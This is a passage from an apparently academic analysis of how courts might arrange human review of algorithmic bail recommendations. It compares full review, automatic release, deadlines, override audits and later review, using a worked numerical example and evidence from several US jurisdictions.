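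A society could reasonably accept somewhat less accurate decisions in return for benefits such as a hearing and useful reasons. Angelova and colleagues' measure of judges' accuracy leaves out the value of being heard. But a hurried approval does not provide a real hearing or useful reasons. In Utah, defendants waited for a judge's first bail decision without a chance to speak.

### What has to happen before a decision takes effect

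The need for an early hearing depends mostly on whether the decision would harm the defendant. A defendant whom a tool recommends detaining needs a hearing before detention or within hours of it, because a later one cannot give back days in jail. A defendant recommended for release has no reason to contest the recommendation, so a hearing only makes them wait. A prosecutor or victim might object, but in most minor cases the court could hear them after release and change the conditions of release. In serious cases, a victim could suffer irreversible harm before that hearing, which is a good reason to limit automatic release to minor charges, as Kentucky does.

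Reasons can come slightly after the decision, as long as the person receives them in time to appeal. When release is automatic, the accountable official could be whoever approved the rule and its cut-off. The case for a named decision-maker is stronger when the state detains a particular person.

Prompt appeal could therefore replace advance review for many lenient decisions, but it is a weak substitute when the decision is harsh and the person has to request the appeal. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm has often happened by the time anyone responds. Even a successful appeal may offer little, as when parole applicants in New York win only a new interview. A better safeguard would start automatically and have a deadline measured in hours.

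In bail cases, review of detention happens only partly in advance, because a person who waits 24 hours in jail for a judge is detained before anyone decides whether detention is justified.

### Comparing ways to arrange review

The example from the theory section can show how much the direction of a recommendation matters. In that example, a tool was wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrected 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and overturned 10 percent of the right ones. Suppose the tool recommends release in 80 cases and detention in 20. Ten of the 80 people recommended for release would offend, and 10 of the 20 recommended for detention would not. Each review takes 15 hours, including the wait.

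| | Released and offend | Jailed but would not have offended | Hours waited by people who then go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Review of every case | 7 | 13 | 1,110 |
| Review of detention recommendations only | 11 | 6 | 75 |

Reviewing every case leaves the total number of errors at 20, but replaces some lenient errors with harsh ones and makes 74 people wait before going home. Reviewing only detention recommendations reduces the total to 17 and almost eliminates the waiting, but 4 more people offend than under full review. For someone who thinks an offence is twice as bad as a needless detention, full review is slightly better before counting the waiting, because its 4 fewer offences outweigh its 7 extra needless detentions. These figures depend on the reviewer being equally good at both kinds of case, which may not be true of a judge who fears blame for a release.

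Courts and agencies can also combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who waits for a reviewer | Who bears the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Everyone | People whom reviewers wrongly detain, and victims of people they wrongly release |
| Automatic effect for lenient recommendations | People recommended for harsh treatment | Mainly victims of people whom the rule wrongly releases |
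| Review of uncertain cases only | People whose cases the tool finds uncertain | People affected by confident but wrong scores |
| Deadline with a default outcome | Everyone, up to the deadline | The public if the default is release, the defendant if it is detention |
| Written reasons for overrides | Everyone | People whom a reviewer would have helped if overriding were easier |
| Audits of overrides by group | Everyone | People whose cases come before the audit finds a problem |
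| Review afterwards | Nobody at first | People harmed before the review |

Little direct evidence supports requiring review of every case, since neither the Dane County trial nor the Utah trial tested the effect of such a requirement. Review can add bias through individual prejudice or through differences between judges.

**Letting lenient recommendations take effect automatically** is the option with the best evidence on delay. Kentucky's version greatly reduced time in jail and nearly closed the racial gap in money bail among those who qualified, but it also increased missed court dates. Any bias in the score, the cut-off or the list of eligible charges remains, and a judge still decides for people just above the cut-off.

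**Review of uncertain cases** is attractive in theory, but no court appears to have tested it. Lykouris and Weng's rule for social media uses reviewers' time efficiently only if the reviewers are accurate. A case can be uncertain because the tool's estimate of a person's risk is imprecise, or because the estimate is precise but the risk is 50 percent. A reviewer with more information can help with the first kind, but the outcome of the second may be mostly chance. Confident scores can also be wrong. The database fault in Allegheny County produced incorrect scores that looked like any others, and a system that sent only uncertain cases to a worker might have missed many of them. If uncertain cases are more common in one group, that group will also wait longer.

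Deadlines can work, since New Jersey's courts nearly always meet theirs. But the state also changed its bail system and pays judges to sit six days a week, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the deadline itself. A court has a strong reason to hurry if a missed deadline means the defendant goes home, but less reason if the defendant stays in jail, because then the defendant bears the harm of the delay. A tight limit could also lead judges to check less carefully or follow stereotypes more, but no study seems to have measured how what happens after a missed deadline affects errors or bias in bail decisions.

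Requiring written reasons does little if almost any reason is accepted, as with Kentucky's judges and New York's parole commissioners. Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve some overrides may have done more to reduce the racial gap, although nobody has isolated its effect. Such rules can also do harm if reviewers find it burdensome to disagree and stop using good information, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A court could reduce this danger by requiring detailed reasons only for overrides that are harsher than the recommendation, but this would encourage leniency, and some of the additional errors would harm victims.

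**Auditing each reviewer's overrides by group** adds no waiting and could reveal prejudice that no single case would show, but it requires many cases. Suppose a judge overrides release recommendations for 20 of 100 white defendants and 30 of 100 Black defendants. The gap of 10 percentage points could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 12 points. A court also has to compare judges with each other, because an audit only within each judge's caseload would miss the pattern Albright found in Kentucky, where most of the racial difference came from which judge heard a case.

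Auditors also need to know people's race, which European privacy law has made difficult. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets organisations that use high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and its preamble states that these organisations' own actions can cause bias. The amendment may therefore allow audits of reviewers as well as tools. No study appears to have tested whether audits reduce unequal treatment. If judges respond to audits by following every recommendation, they will close the gap that arises at review but lose the opportunity to correct bias in the tool.

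**Review afterwards** helps most when the first decision is lenient. In the worked example, a judge could review the 80 releases the next day and recall the same 11 people. The other 69 would go home 15 hours earlier, although 7 of the 11 would still go to jail needlessly and some of the other 4 might offend before the judge reached their cases. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement in bail cases. When the first decision is harsh, the harm from waiting falls entirely on the person, and requiring people to request a review can add bias if some groups are less able to do so. Colorado could study this from 2027 by recording who receives adverse decisions, who asks for a review, how long reviews take and how often they change the result.
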